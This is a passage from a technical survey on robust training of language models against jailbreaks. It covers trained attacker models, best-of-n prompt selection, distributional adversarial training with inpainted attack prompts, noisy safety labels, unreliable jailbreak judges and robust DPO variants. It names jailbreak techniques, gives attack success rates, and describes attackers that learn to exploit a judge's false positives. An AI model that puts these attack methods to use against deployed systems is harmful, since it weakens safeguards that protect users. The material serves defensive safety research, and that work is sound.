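When $\tau$ is zero, the attacker's reward is highest if it sends the single worst prompt every time. This is the correct solution to the problem the attacker was trained on, though people who train attackers call it mode collapse and treat it as a failure of training.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, the average toxicity score of the responses it draws. A prompt that scores 0.9 then appears three times as often as one that scores 0.3, rather than replacing it. Of the method's attacks, 92% succeeded, and it found 134 distinct successful attacks, compared with 17 for an earlier method with the same aim.

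Sampling in proportion to reward implies a centre that gives every string the same probability. Nearly all strings are gibberish, and toxicity classifiers often score gibberish at 0.2 or 0.3, so an attacker that matched this target perfectly would write almost only gibberish. The usual remedy multiplies the reward by a power of the prompt's probability under a reference model, which brings back the reference model as the centre. Kwon and colleagues object that this distorts the target. They set the reward to zero for any prompt whose least likely words fall below a probability threshold and leave other rewards unchanged, so their centre gives all fluent prompts the same probability.

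### Keeping the worst of several attempts

A simpler attacker needs no training. It draws $n$ prompts from a generator, tries each on the defender and keeps the one with the highest loss. This is called best-of-$n$ selection.

For a prompt $x$, let $F$ be the probability that a random prompt from the generator has a loss no higher than $x$'s, and $F^-$ the probability that its loss is strictly lower. If no two prompts have the same loss, then $F - F^-$ is simply $p(x)$, the probability that the generator writes $x$. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-$n$ selection returns $x$ with probability

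$$F^n - (F^-)^n = (F - F^-)\left(F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{n-1}\right) \le n\, p(x)$$

The inequality holds because the second bracket has $n$ terms and none is greater than 1. Selection therefore can't raise any prompt's probability by more than a factor of $n$. The same limit defines the CVaR set with $\alpha = 1/n$ centred on the generator's distribution. A disguise that the generator writes once in a million attempts will appear at most 16 times in a million after best-of-16 selection.

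Best-of-$n$ selection stays inside the CVaR set without reaching its worst case. With many possible prompts, selection multiplies a prompt's probability by about $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the prompt's loss percentile written as a fraction. For $n = 10$, that factor is 9.1 at the 99th percentile and 0.02 at the median, whereas CVaR would give 10 and 0. The KL divergence from the generator is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for $n = 10$. Beirami and colleagues disprove the common claim that the divergence always equals this bound. For example, if the generator has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ is.

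The factor of $n$ applies to one round of selection. If a developer retrains the generator on its winning prompts and repeats the process, the factors multiply, so ten rounds of best-of-2 could raise a prompt's probability by a factor of up to 1,024.

Best-of-$n$ and training with a KL penalty will usually emphasize different prompts, although developers sometimes use the first as a simpler substitute for the second. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when the two give the same distribution. For long outputs whose reward is a sum of local contributions, the difference per token vanishes as the length grows, but a judge normally scores an attack as a whole. For a single choice at the same KL divergence, the two methods agree exactly only if rewards are concentrated just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further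 down. Against a safety-trained defender, the losses look more like the reverse, with most prompts near zero and a few far above.

### Moving prompts instead of reweighting them

Almost every prompt that reaches a deployed model is new, so a KL ball around the training set can't contain the true distribution. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) makes this argument for continuous data and proposes measuring distance differently. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

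$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \left( \min_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\left[d(z,z')^p\right] \right)^{1/p}$$

where $d$ is a distance between individual examples and $\gamma$ is a plan for moving probability from the examples in $\mu$ to those in $\nu$. As with the Sinkhorn divergence, a new prompt is cheap to include if it is close to an old one.

Adversarial training that perturbs each prompt, as CAT does with embeddings, gives a related set of distributions. Each example has its own neighbourhood, and the worst case consists of one point from each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that ordinary adversarial training limits how far each example may move, while a Wasserstein ball limits the average distance. With ten prompts and a limit of 1, adversarial training allows each prompt to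 move a distance of up to 1. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 also allows one prompt to move a distance of 10 if the other nine stay where they are.

Their own method adds a KL limit to the Wasserstein one, with the arguments in the opposite order from the usual KL ball. The worst-case distribution must still cover the moved examples, but with a KL limit of $\gamma$ it can put up to $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of its weight anywhere else, or 9.5% for $\gamma = 0.1$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses the same order so that a generative model can add examples outside the training data. For prompts, that 9.5% could all go to gibberish, so this approach needs a generator or filter that excludes it.

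Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply both kinds of ball to the same training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Its loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

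where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Lowering this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The shift that worries Xu and colleagues is in preferences: the people who use a model may want different things from those who labeled its training data.

Their KL version, KLDPO, gives the existing pairs exponential weights. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, can't search over all the ways to move the data, so it approximates the worst case. Moving example $i$ a short distance $m_i$ raises its loss by at most about $m_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the example. If the root mean square of the distances is at most $\rho$, the average loss can rise by at most about $\rho$ times the root mean square of the gradients. WDPO adds this amount to the ordinary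 loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The penalty only makes the model less sensitive to small changes in existing examples and never produces new ones. The theory behind the approximation assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Translating a request or putting it in the past tense moves it much too far from the original for the penalty to cover.

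In small experiments, both robust versions held up better than DPO when the preferences changed between training and testing. One experiment trained GPT-2 on preferences for text expressing mostly fear and tested it on preferences for anger. DPO did best when the test matched the training, but its performance dropped sharply as the test moved towards anger, while the robust versions stayed stable.

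On six general benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 33% with DPO, 34% with WDPO, which moves the training data, and 39% with KLDPO, which reweights it. Nearly all of KLDPO's gain came from two tests, instruction following (55% to 74%) and mathematics (8% to 19%). With 1 billion parameters, the three averages were within a point of one another, and at 8 billion Xu and colleagues had the computing power to test only KLDPO. The results table omits scores from before preference training, so part of the gain may come from KLDPO avoiding damage that ordinary DPO did. The 3B run used a KLDPO temperature of 0.005, which is so low that a pair with a loss of 0.74 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a loss of 0.69.

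The robust versions also have weaker guarantees. Halving the bound on the error in the model's parameters takes about 4 times as many pairs with DPO and 16 times as many with KLDPO or WDPO, although Xu and colleagues think a better analysis might narrow the gap.

The usefulness of a Wasserstein ball depends on the distance that defines it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns, in discussing robust DPO, that this distance may not match what people consider similar. Prompts about killing a process and killing a person are again an example, because the distance between them may be small even though their meanings are very different.

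The table collects the ambiguity sets:

| Source of the training prompts | Centre | Limit on the worst case | New prompts it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights on collected prompts | Training set | KL divergence | None |
| Attacker with a KL penalty | Attacker's reference model | KL divergence, with a radius that follows the defender's losses | Those the reference model might write |
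| Attacker rewarded for loss alone | None | What the attacker can write | Any, but the optimum is a single prompt |
| Attacker that samples in proportion to reward | All fluent prompts equally | Ratio between rewards | Any fluent prompt |
| Worst of $n$ generated prompts | Generator | Probability rises by at most a factor of $n$ | Those the generator writes |
| Worst $k$ of $N$ generated prompts | Generator | Probability rises by at most a factor of $N/k$ | Those the generator writes |
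| Perturbation of every prompt | Training set | Distance each prompt moves | Those near a collected prompt |
| Wasserstein ball | Training set | Average distance moved | Mostly near collected prompts, a few further away |

### Attackers that find less than they could

A perfect attacker would search these sets, but a real one learns from the prompts it samples, so it can't be rewarded for a disguise it never tries. If the reference model uses a disguise once in a thousand prompts, the chance that it appears among 16 attempts at one harmful behaviour is 1.6%. Disguises that appear early and succeed become more common in the next round, which leaves fewer attempts for the others.

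Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety an attacker loses. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker together with a small defender, Phi-4-mini, and rewarded the attacker with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005, so the formula for $p^*$ favors successful prompts over failures by a factor of at least $e^{200}$. The ideal attacker would write only prompts that succeed, but in the same proportions as the reference model writes them, so no successful disguise would become more common relative to another.

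Tava's attackers lost variety during training. He had them write eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours and measured the average distance between attacks for the same behaviour, using embeddings from a separate model. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, this distance fell to 63%, 61% and 63% of its original value in three runs. The attackers' success rate against the original defender still rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

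The loss of variety came late. In two of the runs, variety first rose, to 141% and 166% of its original value, and no run fell below 75% of that value until at least the tenth update. A developer who checked only at the start of training would have missed the loss.

Some narrowing might occur even with a perfect attacker, because successful prompts may resemble one another more than prompts in general do. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which makes his confidence intervals less reliable. He tried only one penalty weight. He also didn't test whether the narrower attacks produced a weaker defender, which is what a developer most needs to know.

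A direct remedy is to reward variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards an attacker for differing from its own past attempts and reports attacks that are considerably more varied and still effective. But *DiveR-CT* (2024) finds that rewards based on past attempts can encourage variety at first, then lose their effect as training continues.

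An attacker can also earn such a reward by rewording the same few strategies. *PIPETTE* (2026) observed this in attackers that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. These attackers satisfied the diversity term, but their coverage of a separate set of attacks stopped improving during training. *PIPETTE*'s own attacker keeps a dictionary of strategies that have already worked and earns extra reward for succeeding with a strategy that isn't in it.

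*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained an attacker to sample prompts in proportion to a reward, as Kwon and colleagues later did, and found that the balance between success and variety was very sensitive to the temperature. It used this attacker only to collect successful prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them.

### Distributional adversarial training

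Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026) that a model may resist an elaborate optimized attack and still comply when somebody puts the request in the past tense or translates it. They argue that this happens because adversarial training searches hard for the worst change to each training prompt but keeps the set of prompts fixed. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), adds a generator to supply more prompts.

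The generator is LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they can continue a prompt but can't easily work backwards from a response. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere. Hu and colleagues fix a harmful response and have LLaDA fill in a prompt that could have led to it, a procedure they call inpainting. For each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set, they:

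1. generate 1,000 prompts by inpainting;
2. try each prompt on the model they want to protect and have a judge score the response for harm;
3. keep the 16 prompts with the highest scores, or 1,600 prompts in all;
4. train the model on these prompts with a version of CAT, including its embedding perturbations.

A separate term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

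Keeping 16 of 1,000 prompts means training on the worst 1.6%, which multiplies the probability of each selected prompt by 62.5. The result is the worst-case distribution in a CVaR set with $\alpha = 0.016$, centred on LLaDA's distribution of prompts for the given response. But the selection happens once, before training, so these prompts are the worst for the original model and may not be the worst for the trained defender.

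Hu and colleagues prove that if the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, its expected value under the generator's prompts differs from that under real prompts by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of prompts. This bound supports training on the generator's unfiltered output but gives little support for training on the selected prompts. The distance between 1,000 samples and the worst 16 of them is 0.984, and at a distance of 1 the bound is $2M$, which holds for any two distributions.

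The paper's experiment suggests that which prompts are selected matters more than how closely they match real prompts. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%.

The perturbations in the final step show how imperfect optimization can determine what training covers. Hu and colleagues set no practical limit on how far an embedding may move. They limit only the number of search steps, to 20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen. Formally, each prompt's neighbourhood therefore includes every other prompt of the same length. A perfect search would find the same worst case from any starting point, so LLaDA's prompts would add nothing. In practice they add a great deal, so the search must reach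 only a small part of that neighbourhood.

The main tests used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, 1,000 scrambled and oddly capitalized versions of each request, 1,000 sampled responses to the plain request, and inpainting. In the "any attack" column, a behaviour counts as a failure if at least one attack succeeded. The last column is the compliance score on XSTest, which measures over-refusal. LAT perturbs the model's internal activations, and circuit breakers redirect activations linked to harmful content. "LLaDA prompts only" is DAT without the perturbations. All figures are percentages.

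| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled | Plain | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
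| Llama3-8B | LLaDA prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama, at least one attack succeeded for 36% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 77% after MixAT, the next best method. XSTest compliance fell from 66% to 46%, about as much as with other adversarial training. The circuit-breaker model had XSTest in its training data, so its 67% isn't comparable. General knowledge scores hardly changed on Llama, but Qwen's score on an easy science test fell from 86% to 82%.

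DAT without perturbations resisted inpainting well, but scrambled text broke it on 88% of behaviours, presumably because LLaDA rarely generates such text. CAT alone is weak against inpainting instead. The full DAT method removes most of both weaknesses.

When Hu and colleagues selected 16 prompts per behaviour instead of 1, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. The main table has a higher rate, 32%, for DAT with 16 prompts. The models in the scaling experiment had XSTest scores of around 40%, so their greater caution probably explains some of the difference between 22% and 32%.

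But inpainting, by far the strongest attack in the tests, uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training, and almost all of DAT's lead comes from that attack. Judging from their separate success rates, the other four attacks together could have broken between 4% and 10% of behaviours on Llama for MixAT, and between 8% and 18% for DAT. Without inpainting, DAT would be no better than MixAT and possibly worse.

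Hu and colleagues can reasonably reply that inpainting prompts written for Llama also worked on five other models, far more often than GCG's did. This suggests that the prompts exploit weaknesses that language models share. A defence that fails against them on 77% of behaviours has a real gap, even if the attack resembles DAT's training. The tests also used behaviours from a different benchmark than training did.

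The results don't establish how far the protection extends to natural prompts from another source. PAIR comes closest to testing this, since its attacker is a Gemma model that writes readable prompts. On Llama, PAIR succeeded for 8% of behaviours after DAT and 3% after MixAT. On Qwen, the rates were 0% and 2%. With 100 behaviours, these differences could easily be chance. The attacks in the table don't include past-tense or translated requests, the failures that motivated the method.

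## Whether the hardest prompts are informative or mislabelled

Suppose that 2% of the labels in a safety set are wrong, and that the model has learned enough from the other 98% to give all the wrong labels low probability. The wrong labels then have high losses. If they all fall among the 5% of prompts with the highest losses, they make up 40% of that tail, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ would give them 40% of its weight, compared with 2% under average-loss training.

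If a share $\delta$ of the labels is wrong and a fraction $r$ of the wrong ones lands in the worst $\alpha$ of prompts, the tail's error rate is $r\delta/\alpha$. With $\delta = 0.02$, the rate in the worst 5% is 20% even if only half the wrong labels land there. Narrowing the tail raises the error rate, and at $\alpha = 0.02$ every label in the tail could be wrong.

Exponential weights have the same problem. If 2% of prompts are mislabeled and have a loss of 4.0, while the rest have a loss of 0.1, the mislabeled prompts get half the total weight at a temperature of 1 and 6% at a temperature of 3.3. This may partly explain why WARDEN did best with a small radius.

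### DORO's experiments with outliers

Zhai and colleagues first showed the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network on 5,049 examples with average loss, CVaR and $\chi^2$ DRO, and measured accuracy overall and in the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods did worse than average-loss training on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down from one pass through the data to the next. Their losses still fell steadily, so the problem was the objective rather than a failure to optimize it.

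Zhai and colleagues then trained a model on average loss and removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss. They did this five times, with a fresh model each time, removing 1,000 examples in total. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned set, average-loss training did only slightly worse, but both DRO methods got worse and became unstable again.

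The results with flipped labels are direct evidence that label noise harms DRO. The results of removing 1,000 examples are harder to interpret, because those examples are a fifth of the data. Reoffending depends on many things that no record contains, so many of the removed labels were probably correct but unpredictable.

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, trims each batch before applying DRO. With the $n$ losses in a batch sorted from highest to lowest, it drops the first $k = \lfloor \epsilon n \rfloor$ and computes, for CVaR,

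$$\min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha (n-k)} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} (\ell_{(i)} - \eta)_+ \Big\}$$

In the ten-prompt safety set, setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ drops the prompt with loss 4.0. With nine prompts left and $\alpha = 0.2$, no prompt can have more than 56% of the weight. The prompt with loss 1.0 gets 56%, the two with loss 0.5 share the rest, and the weighted loss is 0.78 instead of 2.5.

Dropping the prompt with a loss of 4.0 is correct if it is the mislabeled question about medieval sieges. But if it is the disguised request for help with an attack, DORO gives no weight to the most dangerous failure in the set, while average-loss training would give it some.

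The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs with blond or dark hair, and CivilComments is a set of online comments that a BERT model classified as toxic or not. Each has 16 overlapping groups.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
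| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ² DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ² DRO with trimming | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons. The largest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy also recovered by ten points. CivilComments is the closest of the three datasets to safety training, but the evidence there is weaker because the 95% confidence intervals for CVaR with and without trimming overlap.

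On the two larger datasets, the best settings trimmed very little, dropping one comment from each batch of 128 on CivilComments and two photographs from each batch of 400 on CelebA. When Zhai and colleagues trimmed more on CelebA, worst-group accuracy eventually fell. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training photographs, so a method that trims 1% could in principle discard all of them.

The gains also depended on choosing the best checkpoint with a validation set labeled by group. When Zhai and colleagues instead chose the CelebA checkpoint by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 45.8% with average loss, 39.3% with CVaR and 45.4% with trimmed CVaR. Trimming recovered nearly all the accuracy lost with CVaR but gave no advantage over ordinary training. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a later thesis on representation learning by DORO's first author, concludes that reweighting usually doesn't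 work as expected when the data distribution shifts.

### Why the losses can't settle the question

Zhai and colleagues prove, using an example with two models, that no rule for interpreting the losses can remove the dilemma. In a version with invented numbers, model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of prompts and 10 on the other 1%, while model B has a loss of 1 on every prompt.

If all the labels are right, A's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is $10 \times 0.01/0.05 = 2$ and B's is 1, so B is better. If the labels on the 1% are wrong, those prompts shouldn't count. A's CVaR is then 0 and B's is still 1, so A is better. The training data are identical in the two cases, so a developer who has only the data must choose the same model in both.

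Zhai and colleagues prove a guarantee for trimmed CVaR, provided that the trim is at least as large as the true share of outliers. The worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and $3\alpha^{-1}\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$, where $\sigma$ bounds the root mean square loss. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the second quantity is about $3\sigma$, so the guarantee is too loose to rule out a high loss on a dangerous prompt.

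### How often safety labels are wrong

The best recent evidence comes from WildGuardMix, one of the three datasets behind Olmo 3's safety training. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix and used them to find prompts in the rest with an estimated 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Six students then labeled these prompts without seeing the original labels.

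The students relabelled 1,275 prompts and disagreed with the dataset's label on 27.5% of them. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among prompts with an adversarial disguise, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of plain prompts. Wrong labels were therefore probably most common among the prompts whose labels matter most for safety training.

Changing a label doesn't always correct it. The students' agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students would disagree on about 22% of prompts, not much less than the 27.5% disagreement with the dataset. Much of the noise therefore comes from ambiguous prompts. For example, one student firmly labeled a request for an insult about somebody's hairy back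 as harmful, though many people would allow it.

These prompts had losses between only 0.43 and 1.05, because the classifier gave the labeled answer a probability between 35% and 65%. A loss of 4.0 means that the labeled answer got a probability of about 2%, so the error rate could be even higher among the prompts with the highest loss.

Other datasets also have substantial disagreement:

- *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the labels that different language models gave to BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of samples. It estimates that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels.
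- *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) had 400 items from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset annotated twice, with a kappa of 0.50. The totals barely changed, with 162 items labeled harmful the first time and 170 the second, so a developer who checked only the totals would have missed the disagreement.
- In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators of Llama 2's responses disagreed on about 8% of items before they had written guidelines and about 3% afterwards.

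A correct label for a prompt can also be the wrong training target. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels for prompts alone with labels for the prompt and response together. The two agreed in only 57–63% of cases, depending on the annotator, and most of the disagreement came from safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. If the training target for such a prompt is a refusal, a model that responds safely in some other way has a high loss even though it hasn't failed.

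### How often judges are wrong

In reinforcement learning and attacker training, a judge's score takes the place of the label. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task identified 97% of the harmful responses with a precision of 0.835, meaning about one in six responses it scored as harmful was safe. Three general chat models prompted as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. An attack success rate can therefore change severalfold with the choice of judge.

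Judges do much worse on responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that four open models gave to five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample of 2,746, where guessing would be right half the time, the four judges tested were right only slightly more often. Changing the score at which a response counted as harmful didn't help. Depending on the attack, one judge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one.

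These figures overstate the judges' general error rate, because the human annotators labeled only responses that another automatic judge had already scored as harmful. That filter removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. But attacker training applies the same kind of filter when it keeps the highest-scoring prompts, so the judges' accuracy may also be near chance on the examples it uses.

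Using several judges helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too, with accuracy as low as 17%. Paulus and colleagues scored two of AdvGame's tests with a different judge from the one used in training. This counts in AdvGame's favor, but less strongly because the two judges may share mistakes.

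### How an attacker selects the judge's mistakes

An attacker that searches for high scores will find false positives (safe responses that the judge scores as harmful) along with real failures. Suppose the judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The share of its positives that are real depends on how often attacks work:

| Attempts that draw a harmful response | Judge's positives that are real |
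|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

As the defender improves, a larger share of the attacker's apparent successes are false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts would produce about ten apparent successes even if the defender never gave a harmful response. Distributional adversarial training keeps the 16 highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts for each behaviour, so a rate of 1.6% would be enough to fill all 16 places with false positives.

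A trained attacker makes this worse because it learns from the judge's scores. Suppose one style of prompt produces garbled responses that the judge flags 30% of the time, and another produces real instructions for an attack 5% of the time. An attacker rewarded for each flagged response will learn to write the first style, and more training steps will make it better at this.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in existing attacks. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks optimized their prompts further. In one comparison, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a prompt had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

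The damage from a false positive depends on what the defender learns from it. If the prompt really is harmful and the training target is a refusal, the developer has only wasted an example. But in reinforcement learning, the defender loses reward for a safe response, and if the prompt was also harmless, it learns to avoid a good answer.

A developer can reduce the problem by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only prompts whose responses the judge repeatedly labels harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends something similar for evaluation. This filtering works well against occasional errors, but poorly when the judge mislabels all of a prompt's safe responses as harmful.

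### Preference training with wrong labels

Preference data can be mislabelled, with the better response marked as the worse one. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as sensitive to noise and prone to overfitting. Hard pairs can be harmful even when nobody has deliberately corrupted the data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), including the pairs with the highest validation loss lowered the win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four models. Some of those pairs may have been correctly labelled but too difficult for the models, so the result is evidence against training on the hardest pairs, but it doesn't prove that they were mislabelled.

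Dr. DPO is the best-known attempt to protect DPO from wrong pairs with DRO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe it as optimizing against worst-case pairs, and Wu and colleagues published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\beta'$ is a positive constant. The gradient weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. The minus sign makes this the reverse of exponential weights as used in WARDEN, so pairs with a high loss count for less.

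On the ten-prompt losses, Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ would give the prompt with a loss of 4.0 only 0.3% of the weight, whereas exponential weights at a temperature of 1 give it 81%. The value of the objective would be 0.35, which is below the average loss of 0.66. A worst case over a set that includes the original distribution can never be below the average. In terms of loss, Dr. DPO uses the best case, which is the nearby distribution that the model already fits most easily. The robust versions of DPO by Xu and colleagues use the worst case, although all of these methods have "distributionally robust" or something close to it in their names.

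Dr. DPO doesn't simply favor easy pairs, because DPO's own gradient is small when the model already agrees with the label. If the model gives the labeled preference a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$ and DPO's gradient contains a factor of $1-p$. Dr. DPO multiplies this by $p^{1/\beta'}$, apart from a constant shared by all pairs:

| Probability of the labeled preference | DPO loss | Factor in DPO | Factor in Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
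|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The combined factor is largest at $p = 1/(1+\beta')$, so with $\beta' = 1$ training concentrates on pairs the model is undecided about. This is sensible if the label is usually wrong when the model confidently disagrees with it, but if the model usually has a blind spot in those cases, Dr. DPO would do little to correct it.

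Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dataset after randomly flipping different shares of the preferences. The figures are the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly. rDPO is an existing method that corrects the loss for an estimated error rate.

| Preferences flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
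| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO was best at every noise level, including zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain at zero to wrong labels already in the dataset, which is plausible because annotators often disagree about its labels. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Dr. DPO won 56.7% with no preferences flipped and 61.7% with 40% flipped. These win rates are harder to believe, since there is no obvious reason why corrupting the data would improve the responses.

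Random flips are also easier for the method to handle than real mistakes would be. They affect obvious and difficult pairs equally, so the model can learn the right pattern from the obvious ones and detect many of the flips. The changes that Ferrao and colleagues found were more common among adversarial prompts, where the model has fewer reliable examples to learn from and true failures also have high losses.

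### What each remedy assumes

Trimming assumes that the examples with the highest losses are mostly mistakes, and that the developer knows roughly how many mistakes there are. Dr. DPO makes a softer version of the same assumption. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) adds a filter for poorly fitting observations to another form of DRO. In safety training, the assumption that high-loss examples are mistakes is most doubtful for new ways of disguising harmful prompts, because a disguise that the model has never learned to recognize will have a few examples with very high losses.

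Learnability-based selection means training on prompts where the model seems able to improve. A developer can estimate this with excess loss, which is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss. This method assumes that no model can learn a wrong label, so the reference model's loss on a mislabelled prompt stays high too. When responses only pass or fail, another measure is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share that pass. This measure is largest when half the responses pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

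The two measures differ on a real blind spot, such as a weapons request that the model always answers harmfully. $p(1-p)$, like Prompt-GDRO, gives the prompt little or no weight, while excess loss would keep it if the reference model handles it well. With several reference models, at least one may often do so. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 509 prompts made at least one of seven models fail, but only 18 made all seven fail. Each of the other 491 received a safe response from at least one model.

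A regret objective subtracts the lowest loss that any model could reach on the same distribution:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta')] \Big\}$$

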